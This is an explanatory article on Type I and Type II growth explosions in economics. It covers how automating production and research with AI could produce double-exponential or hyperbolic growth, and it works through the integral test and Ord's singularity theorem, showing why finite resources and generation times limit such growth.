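# Type I and Type II growth explosions and the limits set by finite resources

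## What the two types of growth explosion are

In growth economics, a growth explosion is a path along which an economy's growth rate rises without limit. On a Type I path, the growth rate is still finite at every date. On a Type II path, output reaches infinity at a particular date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. The distinction comes from work on artificial intelligence (AI). If machines could do all the work of making goods, or all the work of research, several standard growth models would follow one of these paths instead of settling down to a constant growth rate. No economy can stay on either path for ever, because energy, land and matter are finite.

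### Some terms from growth economics

The growth rate is the year's increase in output as a fraction of the previous year's output. An economy that makes 100 units of goods this year and 102 next year has grown by 2%. Growth at a constant rate is called exponential growth. It compounds, because the next 2% applies to 102 units rather than 100, so an economy growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years instead of 50.

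A production function is a formula that relates quantities of inputs to the quantity of output, Y. The usual inputs are labour, L, and capital, K, which includes machines, buildings and computers. Another term, A, stands for technology, such as a better method that lets a bakery make more loaves with the same ovens and bakers. Some output can be saved and turned into capital, which economists call capital accumulation. A country that has 300 units of capital, saves 20 units of its output and loses 15 units of capital to wear and tear starts the next year with 305. The number of workers does not rise with output in this way, so labour ends up as the scarce input in ordinary models.

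How much that scarcity matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Trammell and Korinek (2020) explain it through prices in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, a survey of growth models. If an input's price falls by 1% relative to another's and buyers then use 2% more of it relative to the other, the elasticity is two. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. The elasticity between food and other goods is below one, which is why people spent a larger share of their incomes on food when it was scarce. The elasticity between factory-made and handmade goods is above one, so spending shifted towards factory goods as they became plentiful.

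Inputs are gross complements when the elasticity of substitution between them is below one. If it stays below one, the scarcest input limits output however abundant the others become. Inputs with an elasticity above one are gross substitutes, so the plentiful input can sustain growth by itself.

Cobb-Douglas production is the case on the border, with an elasticity of exactly one:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

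The exponent α is also capital's share of income, and it does not change with the amount of capital. With α at one third, roughly its historical value, each doubling of the capital stock raises output by 26% if labour and technology stay fixed. Output can grow without limit this way, but each 26% increase requires twice as much new capital as the one before.

A fixed factor, W, is an input that no amount of investment can increase, such as land or sunlight. If land earns 5% of income in a Cobb-Douglas economy, doubling every input except land multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. The loss is negligible for one doubling, but after twenty doublings, output per unit of the other inputs has fallen by half.

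### Where the definitions come from

Aghion, Jones and Jones introduced the two labels in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2017 paper published as a book chapter in 2019, to organize the various ideas called "technological singularity". They defined a Type I explosion as one where "growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at any point in time", and a Type II explosion as one where output becomes infinite in finite time. In their examples, automating all production of goods leads to Type I if technology keeps improving, and automating all research can lead to Type II.

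Trammell and Korinek adopted both definitions and included them in a longer list of AI's possible effects on growth, which also covers a lower growth rate and a permanently higher one. The September 2025 revision of their survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (first issued in 2023), instead uses the terms double-exponential and hyperbolic growth. Double-exponential growth, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, is the textbook case of Type I. Hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises in proportion to some positive power of the level already reached, is the textbook case of Type II.

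These are the standard cases, but not the only ones. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026), a mathematical study of AI systems that help to build their successors, uses a wider vocabulary. Growth is superexponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, and singular if it reaches infinity at a finite date. All singular growth is superexponential, but some superexponential growth stays finite at every date. A popular equation leaves out this second kind. It sets the rate of increase of some quantity proportional to that quantity raised to a power r. Growth is exponential if r is one, and hyperbolic, and therefore singular, if r is even slightly above one. Ord points out that this gap is a feature of the equation, since other, equally simple equations give superexponential growth that is not singular.

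A one-off gain in output is neither type of growth explosion, though people sometimes describe it alongside them. Aghion and colleagues find that if AI takes over some research tasks and then no more, output ends up higher than it would have been, but the long-run growth rate returns to its old value. This result assumes that the tasks left to people are gross complements to the automated ones and that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A 10% gain spread over a decade would add about one percentage point to growth in each of those years, which is equivalent to getting five years of ordinary 2% growth early.

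The other is a permanent rise to a higher but constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek describe the Industrial Revolution as a historical example, in which global growth went from near zero to over 2% a year. In theory, automation can also cause such a rise. Aghion and colleagues discuss a model by Joseph Zeira, with Cobb-Douglas production, in which long-run growth in output per worker equals the growth rate of technology divided by (1 − α), where α is the share of tasks that machines perform. If technology improves by 1% a year and machines go from performing a third of all tasks to half of them, growth rises from 1.5% to 2% and stays there. A growth rate that climbs for a century and then levels off also belongs here, because it does not increase without bound.

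### Three economies that start at 2%

Take three economies with the same output and the same growth rate of 2% in year 0.

- Economy A goes on growing at 2%.
- In Economy B the growth rate itself grows by 2% a year.
- In Economy C the growth rate in year t is 2% divided by (1 − t/100).

With continuous compounding, output as a multiple of its starting level is e^(0.02t) in Economy A, e^(e^(0.02t) − 1) in Economy B and 1/(1 − t/100)² in Economy C.

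| | Growth rate, year 50 | Growth rate, year 90 | Growth rate, year 99 | Output, year 50 | Output, year 90 | Output, year 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy A (exponential) | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Economy B (Type I) | 5.4% | 12.1% | 14.5% | 5.6 | 156 | 514 |
| Economy C (Type II) | 4% | 20% | 200% | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Economy C's output becomes infinite in year 100, its blow-up date. In that year, Economy B is growing at 14.8% a year and its output is nearly 600 times the original. By year 200, Economy B is growing at 109% a year and its output is a 24-digit multiple of the original. That is absurdly large but still finite, and so is its output in year 201.

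The difference is clearest in how long output takes to double. In Economy A every doubling takes about 35 years. In Economy C the first takes 29.3 years, the second 20.7, the third 14.6 and the fourth 10.4, each about 71% as long as the one before it. A series whose terms shrink by a constant proportion has a finite sum, and here the sum is 100 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a century. In Economy B the first four doublings take 26.3, 17.2, 12.8 and 10.2 years. These times also shrink toward zero, but the nth doubling takes roughly 50/n years once n is large. The sum of such a series has no limit, so infinitely many doublings cannot fit into any finite period.

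Economy B (Type I) has quicker first four doublings than Economy C (Type II), and at year 50 it is both larger and growing faster. Economy C overtakes it in growth rate at about year 80 and in output at about year 94. An observer with good statistics for only the first 50 years would have wrongly picked Economy B as the more explosive.

The type describes how a path ends and gives very little information about how fast the economy is growing at a given date. A version of Economy C with the blow-up date in its formula moved from year 100 to year 10,000 is still a Type II explosion, but its growth rate rises only from 2% to 2.02% over the first century. An economy that jumps to a constant 20% a year is not exploding at all by these definitions, yet by year 50 its output is 22,000 times the original level, compared with four times for Economy C.

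Ord gives similar cases within Type II, where some singular paths grow more slowly than any hyperbola until just before the singularity but still reach infinity in finite time. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that when the feedback in an economy is only just strong enough for an explosion, many decades may pass before it is visible in output.

Much of the debate outside the technical papers is about speed. *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, from the funder Coefficient Giving, discusses explosive growth in terms of 30% a year. Speed may matter more than type for most practical purposes. But an economy could reach 30% on a Type I path, on a Type II path or by a single jump, so evidence that it will reach 30% does not favor any one of the three.

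### Which type the writers on the singularity meant

The idea of a growth explosion is much older than the labels "Type I" and "Type II". In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical progress that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design better machines. In these passages, neither writer mentions an infinite quantity.

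The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the word "singularity", and the inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass audience. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues interpret Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion and Kurzweil as predicting a Type I explosion.

They are plainly right about Kurzweil, who writes in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that growth rates will look vertical but "will still be finite". In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power multiplied by the resources devoted to computing. Computing power is proportional to knowledge and the resources grow exponentially, so knowledge grows double-exponentially. Kurzweil also works through equations that reach infinity in finite time, including one where knowledge grows in proportion to its own square, but rejects them because infinite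 knowledge is hard to imagine with finite matter and energy. In the equation he prefers, knowledge, x, increases at the rate x + x ln x. (Economy B obeys exactly this equation, with time measured in units of fifty years.) He repeats in the book's *Epilogue* that no measurable quantity becomes infinite. A year later, in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) explained that the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, past which an outsider can hardly see, and not to a point of infinity.

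The Type II reading of Vinge is shakier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) writes of "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control" and of a point where existing models must be discarded. That is a claim about what people can predict, and it does not require infinite output or infinite intelligence. The essay does give the Type II reading some support, because Vinge expects machines to create still more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". If the intervals shrink fast enough, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, as in Economy C.

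The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had already put the idea into equations in 1985, in a model that Ord retells. If AI systems do the work of doubling computer speed, and each doubling makes them work twice as fast, then a first doubling that takes two years is followed by one that takes a year, then one that takes half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) assumes that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by a constant factor. As long as people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. Once computers add the knowledge, at a pace proportional to their own speed, speed increases at a rate proportional to its square and becomes infinite at a finite date, so the Type II label fits Moravec's equations better than Vinge's prose.

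The philosopher Anders Sandberg tried to sort out the confusion some years before the economists did. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg 2009) lists nine meanings of "singularity", from accelerating change to the emergence of superintelligence, and puts Vinge under "prediction horizon". The last meaning is infinite progress in finite time, which Sandberg says few people, if any, think plausible. He worries that the word has led readers to assume that every singularity is a mathematical one and to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical. *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on Princeton University's CITP Blog, finds no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity in machine intelligence. That is a sound objection to a literal Type II explosion, but it does not apply to Type I, or to a path that looks like Type II for a while and then stops.

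### What physics rules out

Sandberg argues that a simplified Type II model does not need to hold for all time. It may describe the present and near future well and fail later, when something it leaves out becomes important. Growth theorists, however, have often treated the infinity in a Type II model as a sign that the model is bad. Sandberg describes work that admits only equations in which knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. If the rate of increase of knowledge is proportional to a power of knowledge, only a power of exactly one meets both conditions, and growth is then exponential.

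The demand is also one-sided, because exponential growth cannot go on forever either. Trammell and Korinek observe that basic physics rules out both a Type II explosion and eternal exponential or superexponential growth. Sandberg notes that even an economy that spread into space at the speed of light would reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds. Economy A is therefore as impossible as Economy C if its growth is supposed to last forever. In Trammell and Korinek's view, AI might instead bring about growth that resembles one of these benchmarks for some time, until an input such as land or energy begins to limit production.

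Ord thinks most people who work with singular models already see them this way, and doubts that anyone in the field believes output would actually become infinite. A hyperbola, like an exponential, can fit the early part of a curve that later flattens out. It will probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level of output.

Suppose, for illustration, that resources cap output in all three economies at 10,000 times its starting level, and that each economy follows its formula until it reaches the cap. Economy A reaches it after about 460 years, Economy B after 116 and Economy C after 99. If the cap is instead a million times the starting level, Economy A grows for another 230 years, Economy B for about 19 and Economy C for less than one. The level of the cap therefore matters a great deal for an economy like A, but a hundredfold error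 in estimating it hardly changes the date at which growth must stop in an economy like C. The course of C's growth depends almost entirely on how long the economy can follow its formula before scarce inputs start to slow it down.

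## Growth models that produce each type

The type of explosion a growth model produces depends on how strongly past growth feeds back into present growth. This feedback can come from machines that build more machines and from machines that do research.

### The test for a blow-up date

Suppose that technology, A, improves at a rate that depends only on its current level:

dA/dt = f(A)

If f(A) is 5 units a year when A is 100, the climb from 100 to 101 takes about a fifth of a year. In general, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). The sum of these times, from the starting level A₀ all the way up, is the time that A needs to become infinite:

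t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Ord uses this integral as the test for a Type II explosion. If the integral is finite, A reaches infinity at t*, the blow-up date, but if it grows without limit, A is finite at every date. The function f(A) also has to stay positive as A rises, because A stops rising at any level where f(A) is zero.

| f(A) | Growth rate of A | Time to reach infinity | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
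| kA | k | no limit | exponential |
| kA ln A | k ln A | no limit | Type I |
| kA(ln A)² | k(ln A)² | 1/(k ln A₀) | Type II |
| kA^(1+φ), φ above zero | kA^φ | 1/(φkA₀^φ) | Type II |

With f(A) = kA ln A, where ln is the natural logarithm, the growth rate rises without bound but slowly, doubling only when A reaches the square of its earlier level. A follows a double-exponential path, and the time it needs to reach a given level rises with ln(ln A), which has no upper limit.

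The last row is hyperbolic growth. Because kA₀^φ is the growth rate at the start, its blow-up date has a simple form:

t* = 1/(φ × initial growth rate)

Economy C, which began growing at 2% a year and reached infinity in year 100, follows this equation with φ = 0.5, since 1/(0.5 × 0.02) = 100. With φ = 1 it would reach infinity in year 50, and with φ = 0.01 in year 5,000.

In equations of this kind, only a narrow range of growth rates is faster than exponential but too slow to reach infinity at a finite date. Ord suggests one way a process could fall within that range. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to ln A because researchers learn a little from one another, then f(A) has the form kA ln A. Ord concedes that wasted effort or increasingly difficult research could easily push a process out of this range, although the range becomes much wider if each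 round of improvement takes some minimum time.

The integral runs over every level up to infinity, so no measurement over a limited range can show whether it converges. Ord's example is a measure of AI capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the measure would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never become infinite, even though its early growth looks like the start of a Type II explosion.

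Unlike infinite output, an infinite value of A can have a realistic interpretation when A measures something else. For example, an AI system's mean time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate on some set of tasks reaches 100%.

### Automated production

In the first of Aghion and colleagues' examples, machines can do every task in the production of goods. Labour then drops out of the production function:

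Y = AK

Here A is the output that one unit of capital yields in a year. If the output consists of machines, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The economy invests a share s of its output, and a share δ of its capital wears out each year, so capital grows at the rate sA − δ. If technology improves at the rate g, output grows at the sum of the two rates:

growth rate of output = g + sA − δ

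Suppose g is 2%, s is 25%, δ is 5% and A starts at 0.3. Growth is then 2% + 7.5% − 5% = 4.5%. A doubles about every 35 years.

| Year | A | Growth rate of output | Output as a multiple of its starting level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 4.5% | 1 |
| 35 | 0.6 | 12% | 15 |
| 69 | 1.2 | 27% | 9,600 |
| 104 | 2.4 | 57% | 11 billion |

Two changes from an ordinary economy produce this path. First, capital no longer has diminishing returns, because a new machine does not need a worker to go with it. If technology stayed fixed at A = 0.3, this change alone would give a constant growth rate of 2.5%, with no explosion. Second, better technology makes machines multiply faster. A grows only exponentially, so both A and the growth rate of output are finite at every date, which makes the explosion Type I.

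People might save a smaller share of their income as they became richer. Trammell and Korinek find that the saving rate could rise or fall, partly because automation shifts income from wage earners to owners of capital, who tend to save more. But the interest rate rises with A, which makes saving more rewarding. In their model, saving can fall fast enough to stop the acceleration only if people's response to interest rates shrinks to nothing as their consumption grows.

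It is also enough for capital and labour to be gross substitutes, so machines need not replace people perfectly. Trammell and Korinek also describe an economy in which machines can build machines but consumer goods still need human labour. If those goods follow a Cobb-Douglas production function with α equal to one third, capital growth of 24% a year raises consumption by 8% a year, and workers keep a constant share of income. If capital and labour are gross complements in making consumer goods, consumption does not keep up with the growing number of machines.

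Automation on this scale could also arrive without a sudden advance in AI. Trammell and Korinek consider robots that can do any job but cost too much to replace a worker at today's wages. If wages keep rising and the robots' cost does not, the robots eventually become worth building, so an economy could enter a Type I explosion once it grows rich enough.

### Automated research

The economy above has a fixed rate of technological progress. To see how machines might change that rate, growth theorists add an equation for research, with R as research effort and c as a constant:

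g = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

The returns to research effort, λ, are usually below one because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort speeds up progress by 41%. Research difficulty, β, measures how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, doubling technology halves the growth rate that a given effort can sustain. As long as people do the research and β is positive, technology can grow steadily only if the number of researchers keeps growing.

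If capital does the research while people still make the goods, output is A times a constant labour force. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes capital, and the extra capital does more research. When technology doubles, output doubles, and in time capital doubles too. The extra research effort multiplies g by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of further research divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β.

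With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, each doubling of technology raises the growth rate by 41%. With λ = 1 and β = 3, each doubling cuts the growth rate to a quarter, and growth fades away unless the population grows. In the second case λ/β is one third, the economy-wide estimate that Trammell and Korinek use.

Capital lags behind technology because it builds up from past saving. If it kept pace, g would be proportional to A^(λ−β), and the φ in the integral test would be λ − β. Aghion and colleagues prove that a Type II explosion happens despite this lag in a case where λ equals one. Without depreciation, and in suitable units, technology grows at the rate K × A^(−β) and capital grows at the rate A/K. The product of these rates is A^(1−β), which doesn't depend on K. Technology must eventually grow faster than capital, because if their rates were equal, A/K would be constant and capital would grow steadily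 while technology accelerated. So the square of technology's growth rate exceeds A^(1−β), and the growth rate exceeds A^((1−β)/2). If β is below one, that exponent is positive, and the integral test gives a finite date.

The lag therefore slows the explosion but does not change the condition. With β at 0.5, φ is about 0.25 instead of 0.5, and if technology is growing at 2%, the explosion is roughly 200 years away instead of 100.

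Ord reaches the same condition without assuming any new machines. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, and hold computing power constant. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort rises in direct proportion to A, with no delay for building machines. Then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and there is a blow-up date if λ exceeds β. Ord points out that this is an explosion in the quantity of AI labour, not in intelligence, since each AI researcher is as able as before. The model may understate what is possible, because AI could also work on making its successors more intelligent.

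If λ is smaller than β, automating research still raises the long-run growth rate of technology in Trammell and Korinek's model, from λ/β times population growth to λ/(β−λ) times population growth. If λ/β is one third and the population grows by 1% a year, the rate rises only from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

The temporary effect could be far larger. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips had been doubling about every ten months. A burst of research on that scale would eventually fade if λ stayed below β, but it might first produce the machines that automate production.

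### Capital in both production and research

Once capital contributes to both activities, an explosion needs less from each of them. Take Cobb-Douglas production with a constant population, and let ξ be the exponent on capital in research. Then Y is proportional to A × K^α, and g is proportional to K^ξ × A^(−β). If capital grows in line with output, K is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting this into the research equation makes g proportional to A raised to the power ξ/(1−α) − β. That power is positive, and the explosion is Type II, if

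ξ/(1−α) > β

The term 1/(1−α) appears because capital helps produce more capital. A 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% at first, but some of the extra output becomes capital, which raises output again. Capital eventually rises by 1.54% if α is 0.35 and by 20% if α is 0.95.

Suppose β is 3 and ξ is 1. At α = 0.35, close to capital's historical share of income, the left side of the condition is 1.54, well below 3, so growth does not explode. If machines replaced all labour and fixed factors such as land kept 5% of income, α would be 0.95 and the left side would be 20, enough for an explosion. The threshold is α = 2/3, so an economy with these values could automate much more production than today's without a growth explosion.

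Jones (2026), in *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth*, explains the intuition with "loop gain", the ratio of an improvement's size after one trip around the loop to its size before. In this example, a 1% rise in capital eventually raises technology by ξ/β percent, or 0.33%. At α = 0.35, a 1% improvement in technology therefore leads to a further improvement of about 0.5%, then 0.26%, and so on until the effect dies out. At α = 0.95, the first trip turns 1% into 6.7%, and each later trip amplifies the improvement again. A loop gain of exactly one gives a constant long-run growth rate.

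Even with a large loop gain, the explosion can be gradual, because capital takes time to build. In the α = 0.95 economy without depreciation, the growth rate of output eventually rises by only about 13% each time output doubles. On that path, an economy growing at 20% a year is still about 29 years from the blow-up date.

Aghion and colleagues treat the exponents on capital as the shares of tasks that machines do, as in Zeira's model, and show that a Type II explosion can happen without complete automation. If machines do half the tasks in production and half the tasks in research, and β is 0.5, the left side of the condition is 1 and growth explodes.

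The condition was right, but the last step of the proof they published in 2019 was wrong, as Trammell pointed out to Charles Jones. Trammell supplied a correct proof, and Jones later published a shorter one that OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had found in December 2025. The shorter proof replaces capital and technology with powers of themselves, chosen so that diminishing returns disappear from each equation. It then combines the two equations into one for technology alone and applies the integral test. The integral converges exactly when the loop gain is above one.

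As α approaches one, ξ/(1−α) grows without limit. Fully automated production therefore leads to a Type II explosion however large β is, provided that capital contributes at least somewhat to research. The same production function, Y = AK, gave the slower Type I explosion earlier because technology in that model improved at 2% a year regardless of how much capital there was.

### Tasks that resist automation

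With Cobb-Douglas production, partial automation can raise output without limit, because enough capital can always make up for a shortage of labour. If tasks are gross complements, the tasks that still need people limit total output. For example, if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, machines do 90% of equally important tasks at no cost and without limit, and all workers move to the remaining 10%, output rises a hundredfold and then stops growing. If machines do 99% of the tasks, the limit is a ten-thousandfold rise. Either gain would be enormous, but because both are bounded, neither is a growth explosion.

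Aghion and colleagues simulate a more gradual version, in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year and growth settles at a constant rate. Workers eventually do almost none of the tasks but still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks they do are essential and expensive. The same reasoning applies to research if its tasks are gross complements.

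The evidence Trammell and Korinek cite suggests that capital and labour are gross complements today, or at most Cobb-Douglas, so it is risky to expect an explosion from partial automation. They reply by considering complete automation. Technological progress has always created new jobs for people, but people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and machines with all of them could do the new jobs too.

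The explosion might begin even before every task is automated. Trammell and Korinek report a result by Korinek and Donghyun Suh about an economy in which the number of tasks machines can do grows faster than the stock of machines. There are then too few machines to do all of those tasks, so people keep doing some of them. An extra machine is as useful as extra workers, so capital can drive growth as it does under full automation.

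Even if machines do everything, tasks that are hard to do more efficiently can still limit growth. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about 10¹¹ times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and are constrained by Carnot's theorem, which caps the efficiency of heat engines. In their example of superintelligence, AI improves its own cognitive abilities until they become infinite in finite time. This leads to a Type II explosion of output only if that intelligence can also raise productivity at physical tasks without limit.

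The objection may still allow fast growth. If machines can do the stubborn tasks cheaply, the economy can build more machines and grow at a constant rate, even with no further gains in efficiency. Modest continuing gains at those tasks can make growth accelerate. The objection is therefore much stronger against Type II than against Type I.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Progress may become harder for two reasons, and AI helps with only one of them. The first is the burden of knowledge: researchers have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. This would slow an AI system less if it could absorb far more existing knowledge than a person can. The second is that researchers find the easy ideas first. AI may be better at finding the ideas that remain, but it does not add to them, a point Aghion and colleagues make by comparing research to fishing in a pond.

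Trammell and Korinek give several reasons why λ might nevertheless exceed β once machines do research. People have separate brains that exchange information slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system, so returns to scale might be higher. AI might also find useful combinations of ideas that are too large for a human mind to consider. And research has drawn in less capable people as it has expanded, while an AI laboratory can run many copies of its best model. These are reasons to doubt that estimates from human research carry over to AI, but they do not establish what the new values would be.

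Explosions that involve research alone may also be limited by a lack of information that comes only from real activity, such as factories running or customers using products. If research depends on this information, millions of virtual researchers would soon run short of it unless the rest of the economy grew too. That would weaken the case for the software route in particular, which assumes that AI researchers can keep making progress on a fixed stock of computers.

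Fully automated production avoids the objection for any fixed β, as the Cobb-Douglas condition shows, but β might not stay fixed. If only finitely many useful technologies exist, research difficulty must eventually rise without limit and technology must stop improving. With A at its final level, the economy would then grow at the constant rate sA − δ until something else stopped it.

### Research that cannot run in parallel

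The number of researchers has grown greatly over the past century, while the growth rate of the richest economies has stayed roughly constant. One explanation is that β is positive, meaning that each further advance takes more effort. Another, from a rival school of growth theory, is that a larger population develops more kinds of products, so the number of researchers working on each one stays about the same.

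In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, Trammell finds that nearly all of these rival models have the strange implication that a constant population could reach infinite output in an arbitrarily short time if research moved quickly enough onto ever fewer products. The exception is Alwyn Young's 1998 model, in which putting more researchers on the same product soon achieves almost nothing.

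Trammell finds that assumption reasonable, since perhaps no research team, however large or brilliant, could double an assembly line's efficiency in five minutes. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. In that case, no amount of research effort can raise g above a certain ceiling. Automating only research brings g closer to that ceiling, and growth stays exponential.

When production is automated as well, output is again Y = AK with a constant rate of technological progress, which produces a Type I explosion. The growth rate then depends heavily on the level of the ceiling. If g is 10% instead of 2% in the earlier example, growth starts at 12.5% and reaches 35% after 14 years and 65% after 21 years.

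The ceiling might also rise. Trammell and Korinek suggest that automated research could be easier to run in parallel than human research, and that better hardware could make it easier still. AI has already benefited from the discovery that graphics chips can do much of the work of training a model in parallel. Whether growth would then be Type II depends on how fast the ceiling rose with technology, and they say people can only speculate about that. Historical data do not help much because they can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β, which could be the same for two large values as for two very small ones.

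### Innovation that destroys its own profits

Companies pay for research because a new product or method gives them a monopoly until someone comes up with something better. If innovations arrived ever faster, these monopolies would become ever shorter, and eventually research would no longer pay for itself. Growth could then stay moderate even though the technology for an explosion existed.

Aghion and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each innovation needs a general technology and then a product that uses it. AI speeds up the arrival of general technologies, but only people can develop the products. As the wait for the next general technology shrinks towards zero, every new product becomes obsolete almost immediately. People therefore stop developing products, and growth falls to zero.

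The paper itself gives two replies. First, growth can still explode if machines can also develop the products. Second, if faster general technologies cost money, nobody would keep paying for them once product development stopped, so the process would end before it halted growth. The paper adds that the second reply fails if advanced AI makes general technologies almost free.

The objection also applies only to companies that need a monopoly to recover their research costs, not to governments that fund research directly. Trammell considers whether the pursuit of monopolies has always held back growth by spreading research over trivially different products. If so, automated researchers that coordinated their work on fewer products could set off explosive growth without being more numerous or more intelligent than human researchers were generations ago. Trammell thinks this much less plausible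 than a limit on parallel research, because it would mean that economies have been extraordinarily wasteful for a very long time and that any country, or even a single firm, could have exploited this.

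## Models in which each round of improvement takes time

The differential equations of growth theory contain no delays, so better technology immediately speeds up research, which immediately improves technology further. In practice, each improvement takes time to affect research. An AI system that helps to design a better chip cannot run on that chip until somebody has made it, and a better training method does not speed up research until a company has trained a model with it. Ord argues that such delays make a Type II explosion much harder to reach than the usual equations suggest, even if energy and land never run short.

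The generation time of a feedback loop is the time one round takes. When a microphone picks up a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the generation time is about a tenth of a second, because sound takes that long to travel between them. The volume rises in steps short enough that a continuous equation describes the howl well enough. A round of AI research, by contrast, can take months or years.

### The singularity theorem

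Suppose that each round raises technology, A, by an amount that depends on its current level:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

If A starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it, A grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 in the first four rounds and passes three million in the fifth. The matching differential equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at time 1. With one round per unit of time, the stepped version has only reached 2 by then. It grows double-exponentially but never becomes infinite, because any finite number of rounds adds only a finite amount.

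A can therefore become infinite by some date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before it. Let Tₙ be the generation time of the nth round and ΔAₙ the gain from it. Ord's singularity theorem states that A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these hold:

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. If the Zeno condition fails, the generation times have no finite sum, and only finitely many rounds are complete by any given date. If the boundlessness condition fails, the gains have a finite sum, and A stays below a fixed limit. If both conditions hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a finite date, and A grows past every level before then.

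However large the gain from each round, A cannot reach infinity in finite time if the rounds shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has 620 digits after 25 months, but it always stays finite because the total time for the rounds, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit. In another example, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A has risen by only about 14 after a million rounds, which take 13.5 years, but it reaches infinity soon after year 100.

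A fixed minimum generation time rules out a Type II explosion. If every round takes at least a month, at most 1,200 rounds fit in a century, and A is still finite after them, however large each gain is. The doubling time can still shrink towards zero, as it does in Economy B, because later rounds may contain more and more doublings.

### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In Ord's simplified version of Solomonoff's model, each doubling of computer speed takes half as long as the one before, so speed reaches infinity in month 48. Solomonoff's original model, a pair of differential equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), also includes money. The cost of computing halves every four years while people do all the research, and every two years once AI has doubled the size of the research community. If a year's spending on AI would buy, at the starting price, the equivalent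 of all human computer scientists, the model reaches infinity in 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but still thought the research community was very likely to expand a hundredfold within the 11 years.

If each doubling in the simplified version must take at least one month, the first five still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total, and make computers 32 times as fast. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, as does every later doubling. Speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 4,096 a year, and by month 60 it has doubled 18 times, to about 262,000 times its starting level. Because the growth rate no longer rises, this is neither a Type I nor a Type II growth explosion.

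| Shortest possible doubling | Floor takes effect | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | month 42 | 16 | 64 |
| 1 month | month 46.5 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 1 week | month 47.6 | 256 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

Changing the minimum time per round hardly affects when that minimum takes effect, but it greatly affects growth over the following year. With a minimum of a week, some other limit would almost certainly stop growth before month 60, and the absence of a true singularity would make little practical difference.

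If rounds have no minimum length, computer speed can reach infinity in a finite time without doubling every round. Moravec thought it too optimistic to assume that every addition to knowledge multiplies speed, because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete. If speed rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, for instance because computers become both faster and more numerous, it reaches infinity in a finite time. The same contrast appears if each generation of computers designs the next. Suppose the first design takes two years. If the nth generation is n times as fast as the first, the next designs take 12, 8 and 6 months, and the total time grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they take 6, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and infinitely many designs fit into 3.3 years.

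*SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) explored the border between growth that reaches a singularity in finite time and growth that does not, using equations with more and more logarithms. Ord finds that the Zeno condition puts this border in the same place as the integral test for differential equations. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, there is no singularity on either side of the border.

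### The phases Ord expects

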